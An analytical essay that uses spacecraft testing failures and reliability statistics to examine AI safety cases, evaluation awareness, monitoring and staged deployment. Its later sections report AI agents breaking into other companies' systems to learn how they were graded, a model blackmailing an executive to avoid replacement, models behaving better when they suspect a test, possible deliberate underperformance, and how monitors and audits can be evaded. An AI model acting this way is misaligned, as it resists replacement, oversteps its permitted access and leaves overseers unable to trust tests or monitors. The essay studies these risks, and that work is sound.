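Hubble's corrective optics cost about $50 million, far less than the shuttle flight that delivered them. Keeping the telescope serviceable also meant keeping it in a low orbit, where the Earth blocks much of the sky and the telescope passes from sunlight into shadow about every hour and a half. The resulting temperature swings bent the supports of its first solar arrays and caused a wobble that astronauts had to fix. Webb's designers chose a distant orbit, where the telescope could stay cold, and gave it mirrors that controllers can adjust from the ground.

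Spare memory, backup motors and extra fuel all add mass, and designers have to decide whether to include them before knowing what will fail. NASA's *Galileo High Gain Antenna (HGA) Failure (1991)* (1997) recommends fault-tolerant designs for mechanisms that work only once and have no backup. Galileo's antenna would have needed a mesh that could fold itself without snagging, as well as a few wires to run the motors backwards.

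If a $1 billion spacecraft has a 2 percent chance of a stuck antenna, and a reversible drive would free it half the time, the drive is worth at most 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million. The drive is a good purchase only if the same money would not do more to prevent the jam.

Sending new commands to a spacecraft also carries the risk of sending a wrong one. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for more than six years when, in November 1982, controllers sent a command meant to improve how its batteries charged. The command overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and controllers never regained contact. Teams reduce this risk by first trying each change on a copy of the spacecraft, as ESA did with Huygens. They must then keep the copy working, and keep people who understand it, for as long as the mission lasts.

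## What tests of the parts can establish about the whole

No team can plan on a rescue, so before launch it has to argue that the spacecraft will work. The argument normally has four premises:

1. Each part meets its specification.
2. The interfaces between the parts behave as the designers assumed.
3. The model that joins the parts, including its picture of the environment, is right.
4. The spacecraft as built matches the design.

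If all four premises are true, the whole should work. If each has a 3 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 12 percent. A false premise does not always end a mission, though. Webb's optics drifted faster than its models implied and Curiosity touched down at the wrong speed, but both missions had enough margin to tolerate the error.

The table sorts failures and surprises by the premise that proved false. Some would fit under two premises. For example, Schiaparelli's engineers were wrong about both the parachute and how their sensor behaved at its limit.

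| False premise | Case | Failure or surprise | Ground check that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Hubble | Misshapen mirror | Comparison with a second measuring device |
| Interface | Mars Climate Orbiter | Thruster data in the wrong units | End-to-end test of the ground software |
| Interface | Mars Polar Lander (probable cause) | False touchdown signal | Opening the legs again with the wiring corrected |
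| Interface | Huygens | Receiver could not follow the shifted data rate | Realistic radio test |
| Interface | Webb | Stray light in NIRCam | No practical one, but a better interface specification would have prevented it |
| Model | Schiaparelli | Rocking saturated a sensor | Turning the sensor faster than its limit |
| Model | Curiosity | Touchdown slightly too slow | Comparison with a more detailed gravity map |
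| Model | NASA's 30-metre test parachutes | Cloth tore below loads it had survived | Supersonic test, which revealed it |
| Model | Webb | Optics settled three times too fast | Timing test, which engineers judged too complex |
| Build | Webb | Film around the mirror pulled tight | Cold test, which revealed it |
| Build (probably) | Galileo | Antenna ribs jammed | Unclear |
| Unknown | Beagle 2 | Silence after landing | Possibly the cancelled drop test |

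Only Hubble failed because a part missed its specification. Tests catch most bad parts before flight, so a list of flight failures doesn't show how often factories make them.

For Hubble, Schiaparelli, Huygens and the two Mars spacecraft lost in 1999, investigators could name a ground check that would probably have exposed the fault. These cases don't show how many flight failures better testing would prevent, because the investigators already knew where to look, whereas a project has to choose among thousands of possible checks before launch. Investigators also can't identify the test that would have caught a failure if they never find its cause.

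### 344 ways to fail

The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 potential single-point failures. If the failures were independent and each item worked with probability p, all 344 would work with probability p³⁴⁴.

| Chance that each item works | Chance that all 344 work |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3% |
| 0.999 | 71% |
| 0.9997 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 97% |

Engineers cannot realistically show a reliability of 0.9997 by trials alone. An item that fails with a small probability q will pass n trials with a probability of about e^(−nq). This falls to 5 percent when nq is about 3, so n trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that q is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that q is below 0.0003, engineers would need about 10,000 flawless trials of each kind of item. The rule is inaccurate for very small n, but the exact formula shows that three flawless unfoldings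 of Webb's sunshield would have established, with 95 percent confidence, only that its chance of failure was below about 63 percent.

Engineers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the item came to failing. Suppose they measure the friction in ten hinges and find an average resisting torque of 1 newton-metre, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the spring supplies 3 newton-metres, friction would have to be 20 standard deviations above average to stop a hinge. Merely recording that all ten hinges passed would not have ruled out a failure rate of 26 percent. But the measurements apply to the flight hinge only if it resembles those ten, which engineers have to ensure through design, controlled assembly and inspection.

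Kalia and colleagues used this kind of evidence to estimate that each of Webb's release devices had a probability of 0.9994 to 0.9996 of working. If the 178 devices fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 90 to 93 percent. Yet Leitner and Hyde put the risk that a failed deployment would ruin the mission at no more than 2 percent. The two estimates are compatible only if most failed releases would not have ruined the mission or if the device figures were too pessimistic.

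Assuming that faults are independent is usually cautious when every part must work, because if faults tend to occur together, more spacecraft have none. The same assumption is dangerous for backups, because a fault that disables the main unit may also disable the spare, as one would have done with both of Huygens's receivers.

### Programs that fail together

Some engineers have tried to provide backups for software through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the output is chosen by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

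Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 percent of the tests.

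Two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 tests if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. Several students had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at JPL, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately go wrong in the same places.

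Voting still made the software about 17 times more reliable. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and the average group of three failed about 40 times. Given the individual failure counts, the average group would have failed only about once if its programs had failed independently, making voting more than 600 times more reliable than a single program.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's result on casual programming and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested independence in their own experiments and that, where they had published failure rates, their programs had failed more often than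 Knight and Leveson's. A NASA-led study provided a stronger answer. It used 20 programs developed with a method close to the critics' own and also found that failures were not independent. However, the original result covers only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson never concluded that N-version programming was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus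 one Good Version*, likewise report that diverse software was more reliable on average than a single version in earlier experiments.

The same caution applies to the paired models that NASA used for Webb and for its Mars landings. The experiments suggest that the teams' errors might have coincided even if they had worked on the same problem without sharing data or code. A second model is worth having, but engineers cannot multiply the two models' chances of error to get the chance that both are wrong.

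### How far testing can go

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines how long it would take to test the software that flies an airliner. The usual requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one test computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

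Finding and repairing faults does not solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the airliner requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Voting helps only if engineers can show that the versions rarely fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has a 92 percent chance of revealing no joint failure. If the team then assumes the versions fail independently, it will claim a failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, more than 300 times lower than the real one. Experiments can expose dependence in fairly unreliable programs but cannot show that extremely reliable ones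 are independent.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, accept that tests cannot demonstrate such extreme reliability, but they object to statistical models of software much more broadly. They point instead to nearly 30 years of service by aircraft software developed under the industry's standards. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that a service record is itself statistical evidence, and that it accumulates only after an aircraft enters service.

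Testing can demonstrate modest levels of reliability. The software-based main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, partly because it had a hard-wired backup. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure.

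There is no fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that decides which answers are correct can be trusted. Hubble's flawed mirror passed its acceptance test because the test equipment was faulty.

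A robotic spacecraft does not need an airliner's reliability, and its software can go through thousands of simulated landings. The complete vehicle is harder to test because there is only one, but designers can make its reliability easier to analyze. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is practical only if few components interact and their interactions are simple. By that standard, Roman, with its rigid mirror, was much easier to assess than Webb.

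### Uncertain inputs and missing effects

Schiaparelli's Monte Carlo simulations varied uncertain inputs but could not reveal an effect that the model left out. Running ten times as many simulations cuts the sampling error to about a third but does not reduce the error from a missing effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8,000 simulated landings all succeed. The rule of three puts the chance of failure below 0.04 percent if the model is right. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the model omits an effect that would destroy one lander in five. That adds 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, to the risk. Another 72,000 successful simulations would barely reduce the total, but a test in more realistic conditions might reduce it much more by showing whether the effect exists.

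The 5 percent has to come from judgement, which makes many engineers uncomfortable. Littlewood and Strigini think such doubts should still go into the calculation as probabilities, since they exist whether or not anyone writes them down. I am more persuaded by the practical argument that, without an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, engineers cannot compare the value of another month of simulation with that of another parachute test.

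A model uncertainty factor is similarly limited, because it covers only errors in the size of effects that the model includes. Before the cold test, Webb's models did not include the tight film around the mirror, so they predicted zero distortion from it, and multiplying that by 1.5 still gives zero. An unassigned reserve, like the 66 nanometres in Webb's error budget, can absorb an effect that nobody has listed, if the effect is small enough.

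In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) also argue that the main difficulty is establishing that a computer model's equations describe the physical world. They consider this much harder than checking whether the computer solves those equations correctly, which analysts can do with high confidence.

### Whether a model can be verified

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) go further, arguing in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can ever verify a numerical model of a natural system. They were writing about models of groundwater and rock, including those used for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

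"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" uses "verify" to mean "show to be true", and argues that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof. A model of nature depends on incompletely known inputs and on measurements that rest on further assumptions. It may be wrong even if its predictions match the data, because a different model might match them equally well or two errors might cancel. Matches therefore confirm a model by degrees, more strongly as they become more numerous and varied, but never prove it.

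Part of the disagreement is about what "verify" and "validate" mean. Spacecraft engineers verify that hardware meets written requirements, which a test can often establish, and they validate a model only for a particular purpose. Oreskes and colleagues object that someone must still show that the standard for "good enough" is adequate. Schiaparelli supports their objection, because its software met requirements that rested on false assumptions. Ecologists have had the same dispute, and Rykiel (1996) notes in *Testing ecological models* that some consider validation essential and others impossible.

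The total of Webb's optical disturbances matched the prediction better than the separate disturbances did, because the errors cancelled. Anyone who had measured only the total would have thought the model more accurate than it was. The data on Curiosity's early slowing fit either denser air or higher drag.

The argument is weaker for hardware that engineers design themselves. They can measure the parts separately, change one condition at a time and choose a design that is easy to model. They can also make a precise prediction before they have flight data to fit the model to. Webb's thermal model predicted the temperature of NIRCam's radiator to within 0.1 kelvin, and most wrong models would have missed by more. Groundwater modellers, by contrast, often adjust a model until it reproduces past measurements. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such models, none of which accurately predicted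 later events.

A launch decision also requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the margins, as Webb's timing error was, not that the model be true. On Mars, the margins have to cover errors in modeling an atmosphere that engineers did not design and have not fully measured, so the warning about natural systems applies there almost unchanged.

### Sixteen attempts to land on Mars

Flight results test the whole argument at once, but there are few of them. The Planetary Society's *Every Mars landing attempt as of June 2020* (2020) lists eight successes and one failure for NASA, two failures for ESA and three for Russia. It wrongly gives the total as 12 attempts; these figures add up to 14. Perseverance landed in February 2021 and China's Zhurong rover that May, according to The Space Report's *Mars Missions*. Nobody has attempted a landing since. SpaceX hopes to send Starship to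 Mars, but *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reported in October that it still had major capabilities to demonstrate first.

| Agency or country | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 10 | 9 |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| ESA | 2 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

The count leaves out NASA's two small Deep Space 2 probes and the Soviet Mars 7, which missed the planet. It treats Mars 3 as a failure because, according to Popular Science's *Most Missions To Mars Don’t Survive*, the lander fell silent 14.5 seconds after touchdown. It also assigns the British-built Beagle 2 to ESA.

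NASA has succeeded in nine of its ten attempts to land on Mars. At 95 percent confidence, that record is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 percent to almost 100. Its last six landings all succeeded, but a run of six would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding throughout even if each landing had only a 61 percent chance. The sky crane has worked both times it was used, which would also have about a one in 20 chance if its success rate were only 22 percent. These calculations treat the landings as repeated trials of one system, but the landers differed in size, design and landing site.

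The comparison between agencies is just as fragile, because it depends on how Beagle 2 is counted. NASA and ESA have made 12 landing attempts between them, with three failures if Beagle 2 is counted as one. If the agency made no difference, both ESA landers would be among those three only 4.5 percent of the time, which would suggest that NASA is better at landing. But Beagle 2 almost certainly landed softly and failed afterwards. If it counts as a landing, two failures remain, and ESA would have at least one of them 32 percent of the time by chance.

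Engineers learned far more from the measurements Curiosity made during its descent than from the fact that it landed, which adds only one success to the table.

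## What the spacecraft record suggests for AI deployments that cannot be rehearsed

Engineers could make sixteen attempts to land on Mars because losing a lander wastes money and years of work but leaves people able to build another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that a serious failure with a sufficiently capable AI would leave nobody to try again. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the core argument of their 2025 book is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

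### The claim that there is only one attempt

The book compares AI with space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. Developers can safely experiment on an AI system only while it is too weak, or too confined, to do irreversible harm. Once a system can do such harm, developers must infer its safety from tests made under other conditions. If they are wrong, they may get no chance to correct the mistake.

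Yudkowsky compares spacecraft with artificial superintelligence (ASI) at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to receive corrections by radio, but a faulty correction cut off radio contact. Mars Observer probably exploded because fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightless flight, which NASA could not have reproduced in a vacuum chamber.

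He adds a difficulty that no spacecraft has. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing. Similarly, an AI system that reasons well may see that it could not get away with misbehaving during a test.

Critics often reply that developers will get many tries, since they release many models and most mistakes are minor. Yudkowsky answers that a project can allow only one attempt even if its parts allow many. A shoe company can redesign a shoe repeatedly, but most founders get one chance at the company. Webb's engineers likewise corrected dozens of faults on the ground but had only one launch.

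The lack of a second chance is not enough to establish the argument, though. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to make an AI system do what its developers intend, whether a system that failed to do so would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. A reply posted under Yudkowsky's essay accepts that there will be a first critical attempt, but its writer thinks the disagreement is about how much developers can learn beforehand from weaker systems.

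Spacecraft engineers have had mixed results from tests that don't fully reproduce flight conditions. Tests of separate pieces let the Webb telescope's team predict a radiator's temperature almost exactly, but slow tests misled NASA about its 30-metre parachutes. Engineers knew which conditions determined the radiator's temperature, but they had not realised how much the way a parachute inflates affects its cloth. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than either team, because they understand their systems far less well than NASA understands physics. In his view, good engineers in fields where full rehearsal is impossible are distinguished by their refusal to take on projects too far beyond their understanding.

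### Releasing a system in stages

The main practical reply is that developers can move from the laboratory to irreversible stakes in stages, giving a model to a few testers, then to their own staff, then to paying customers, and withdrawing it if it misbehaves. Webb's controllers could similarly pause between steps as the telescope unfolded, although a lander cannot stop halfway down.

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested this reply. During evaluations at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the episode as support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from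 causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

Staged deployment works if people notice trouble faster than it grows. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and started attacking other companies in July, and that the public learned of them only at the end of July. A two-month delay was short enough for agents of that ability, but it might be too long for stronger ones.

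Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, as opposed to widespread use, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The harm came before the first stage that was supposed to have consequences. Anyone planning a staged release therefore has to count testing as a stage.

### A safety case taken apart

Before each stage, somebody has to argue that the next one is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. Like Webb's team, they use evidence about separate pieces, and assumptions that connect those pieces, to argue that the whole is safe.

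In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) combined tests of ability, audits of behaviour, monitoring data and experience with similar models. The company found strong reassurance against harms that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without being caught, and less against others. It also concluded that the argument covered Claude Opus 4.1, which was similar enough, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Huygens's engineers could have used such a rule for their receiver, which was based on a design for Earth orbit.

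Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more elaborate. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. This part covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. It considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, or a model copying itself to outside computers. The argument rests on eight numbered claims. The table analyzes five of them, and its last column gives the assumption needed to get from the evidence to the claim.

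| Claim | Evidence | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Known misalignment will do little harm | Observed cases look like overeager attempts to finish a task | The cases nobody has seen are like those observed |
| 3. Severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Earlier models showed none; models trained to misbehave were easy to spot; audits found none | A natural fault would be no subtler than a planted one, and the model did not adapt to the audits |
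| 4. Severe misalignment confined to certain situations will do little harm | Similar but weaker evidence; current models would fail at one of the many steps required | Ability will not jump between assessments |
| 5. People will probably catch and stop harmful actions | A model would try repeatedly, and monitors would see at least one attempt | The monitors do not miss every attempt for the same reason |
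| 7. The eight routes are enough to consider | Staff searched for others | They did not overlook an important one |

Claim 7 has the weakness of Schiaparelli's parachute model, since careful work on the listed effects cannot reveal one that nobody listed.

An example with invented numbers shows the weak point of Claim 5. Suppose a model makes 20 harmful attempts and monitors have a 30 percent chance of catching each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 20 escape detection is 0.7²⁰, or 0.08 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the model makes every attempt with a method the monitors cannot detect, the chance that all 20 escape is at least 5 percent, about 60 times higher.

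Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving signs. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly treats the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a severe fault before testing, and models without one always pass. A clean audit cuts that chance to about 0.6 percent if audits expose such faults 95 percent of the time, but only to about 7 percent if the model can hide well enough that they expose them 30 percent of the time.

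In Claim 6, Anthropic says only that people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if Claim 3 were false. Claim 3 is therefore close to a single point of failure in the argument, and it relies on Claim 1.

Anthropic acknowledges most of these problems. It says its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, may change suddenly as they grow, and may recognize tests more often. Readers can at least see which assumptions to challenge, which they could not do with Perkin-Elmer's "certified" measuring device.

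### METR's verdict, and a margin that shrinks

Anthropic asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the misalignment section of its Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

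In engineering terms, METR considered the margin adequate even though it doubted the model. That can be a sound basis for a launch, as Webb's harmless timing error showed.

Spacecraft margins in mass or power shrink on a schedule, as engineers replace estimates with measurements. But a margin that depends on a model's lack of ability shrinks whenever the developer makes a better model, whether or not anyone has learned more about its safety. It may also be shrinking faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

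Someone also has to test whether the model really lacks dangerous skills. A test crew can pull on a spacecraft hinge until it breaks, but a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could do badly on purpose.

### Parts, models, checks and recovery

The first premise of a spacecraft's safety argument is that each part meets its specification. A large language model has no such parts. Its developers specify the training procedure, but nobody specifies the function of each of the billions of numbers that training sets. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made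 a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

This puts AI developers in the opposite position from Webb's engineers, who could test the parts thoroughly but never the whole observatory. Developers can run the whole model as often as they like, but they cannot predict its behaviour from tests of its parts.

They also lack a validated model like the one Webb's engineers used to predict how the telescope would respond to an attitude it had never been in. They mostly extrapolate from earlier AI models and from behaviour in tests, and Anthropic's own experiments show how rough such predictions are. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of software tools to safety exercises in which the tools were of no use. They were surprised that this substantially reduced misbehaviour elsewhere,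 a welcome result that a validated model would have predicted.

Without such a model, there is no prediction for a model uncertainty factor to multiply, and there is no agreed unit for a tendency to undermine oversight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the AI models to do well on them.

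Independent checking carries over to AI more easily, although AI developers have so far allowed less of it than NASA does. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much better access for the later assessment of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's reading of that evidence. Review can still improve a safety argument. METR (2026) examined an unredacted text of an earlier sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed a revised version within weeks.

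The August report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but lacks the independence that NASA requires of its software analysts. Knight and Leveson found that programmers working separately made some of the same errors. A model reviewing an argument about similarly trained models seems at least as likely to share their blind spots.

Recovering from a failure is in some ways far easier with an AI model than with a spacecraft. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or return to an older version, whereas Galileo's controllers tried for years to free three stuck antenna ribs and failed. But the company cannot recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it up, are on other people's machines. Switching a model off also does not undo what it has done. Yudkowsky's point about Viking 1, that a fault can disable the means of correcting faults,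 applies here too, and a capable AI system might disable them deliberately rather than by accident, as happened on Viking.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas Hubble's mirror had the same shape whether or not anyone was measuring it. Researchers call the ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness" and began to measure it systematically in 2025.

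Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on chats, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

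A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where they could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so something else about those runs may explain part of the gap.

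Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing cause and effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking, and the rate of such rule-breaking across 26 kinds of test fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. They then edited the model's written reasoning. Adding the thought that this was a test of alignment made covert rule-breaking rarer, and removing such thoughts made it more common. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the tests.

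The error this causes can be large. Suppose the difference between Claude Opus 4's two rates was entirely due to whether it believed it was being tested, and it recognised 80 percent of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1, or about 16 percent, even though the rate in situations it believed were real was 55 percent. More tests of the same kind would make the 16 percent estimate more precise without correcting it, much as repeated measurements with Hubble's null corrector would have confirmed the wrong mirror shape.

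Testers often rely on what a model writes to judge whether it suspects a test. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers also looked inside the model for patterns of activity linked to that suspicion. When they suppressed those patterns, misbehaviour increased in some tests. The speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites this work as an influence on his team's change of direction. Engineers don't need an equivalent check for a spacecraft's mirror, because a mirror can't suspect that it is being tested.

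By late 2026, a model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it was thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If fewer models mention that they are being tested, it could now mean either that fewer recognise the test or that fewer write down that they recognise it.

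Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of the opposite mistake. Testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it on the open internet, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. Models that learn to treat odd situations as exercises may behave recklessly in real ones. A model whose errors are always on the side of caution would therefore be preferable to one that is merely good at telling exercises from real situations.

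### Training on the test

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop the blackmail and similar behaviour. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Then they trained copies of the model on different material. A token in the table is a word or piece of a word.

| Additional training | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
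|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are equally good on these tests alone. But the copies trained on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve on separate automated audits of other behaviour. The copy trained to give advice did best on an older version of those audits, although its training looked much less like the tests and used 1/28 as much material. The paper describes training directly on those dilemmas as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

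Perkin-Elmer used one null corrector both to polish Hubble's mirror and to accept it, so the acceptance test could not reveal an error in the corrector. Anthropic made the same mistake when it trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on contrived dilemmas like the ones it used to test for blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but handling those dilemmas well is different from behaving well in general, and in situations far from its training the model misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

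The separate audits provided the independent check that the refractive null corrector could have provided in 1981. They stay useful only while nobody optimises against them. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their training data. A team that keeps whichever variant scores best on an audit will gradually build the audit's errors into the model, even if no audit question appears in the training data.

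The advice may have worked because Claude, after drafting each piece, rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. They concluded that it helps to teach the reasons for good behaviour along with examples of it. That conclusion comes mostly from older and smaller models, and Lindsey wrote seven months later that alignment training still often generalises poorly.

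### What is easier to check in software

AI developers have an advantage over spacecraft teams. Every copy of a model is identical, so the model they test is exactly the one they release. Workmanship errors like those that tightened the film around Webb's mirror cannot arise between testing and release. The rest of the configuration can still differ. Testers looking for dangerous hacking skills usually switch off the safeguards that customers get. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it reveals little about the product as sold.

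AI trials are also easy to repeat. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate was probably between about 11 and 35 percent. Engineers could not have unfolded Webb's sunshield 43 times. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, which is feasible for software. The result applies only to situations like those in the sample, however.

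The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which made the test realistic but also made the harm possible. It no longer does this by default. Spacecraft engineers rarely face this conflict between realism and safety, because a realistic vacuum chamber does not endanger people outside it.

Researchers can also rerun a situation and change a single detail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in it a name other than Claude. This suggested that the model was falling back on stories about AI from its early training, and they tested that explanation by training on stories about well-behaved AIs.

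Developers can read every number inside a model at every step, while Galileo's engineers had to infer the shape of an antenna from a shadow and a motor current. But it is hard to know what the numbers mean. Anthropic has tools that translate internal activity into text, and it uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

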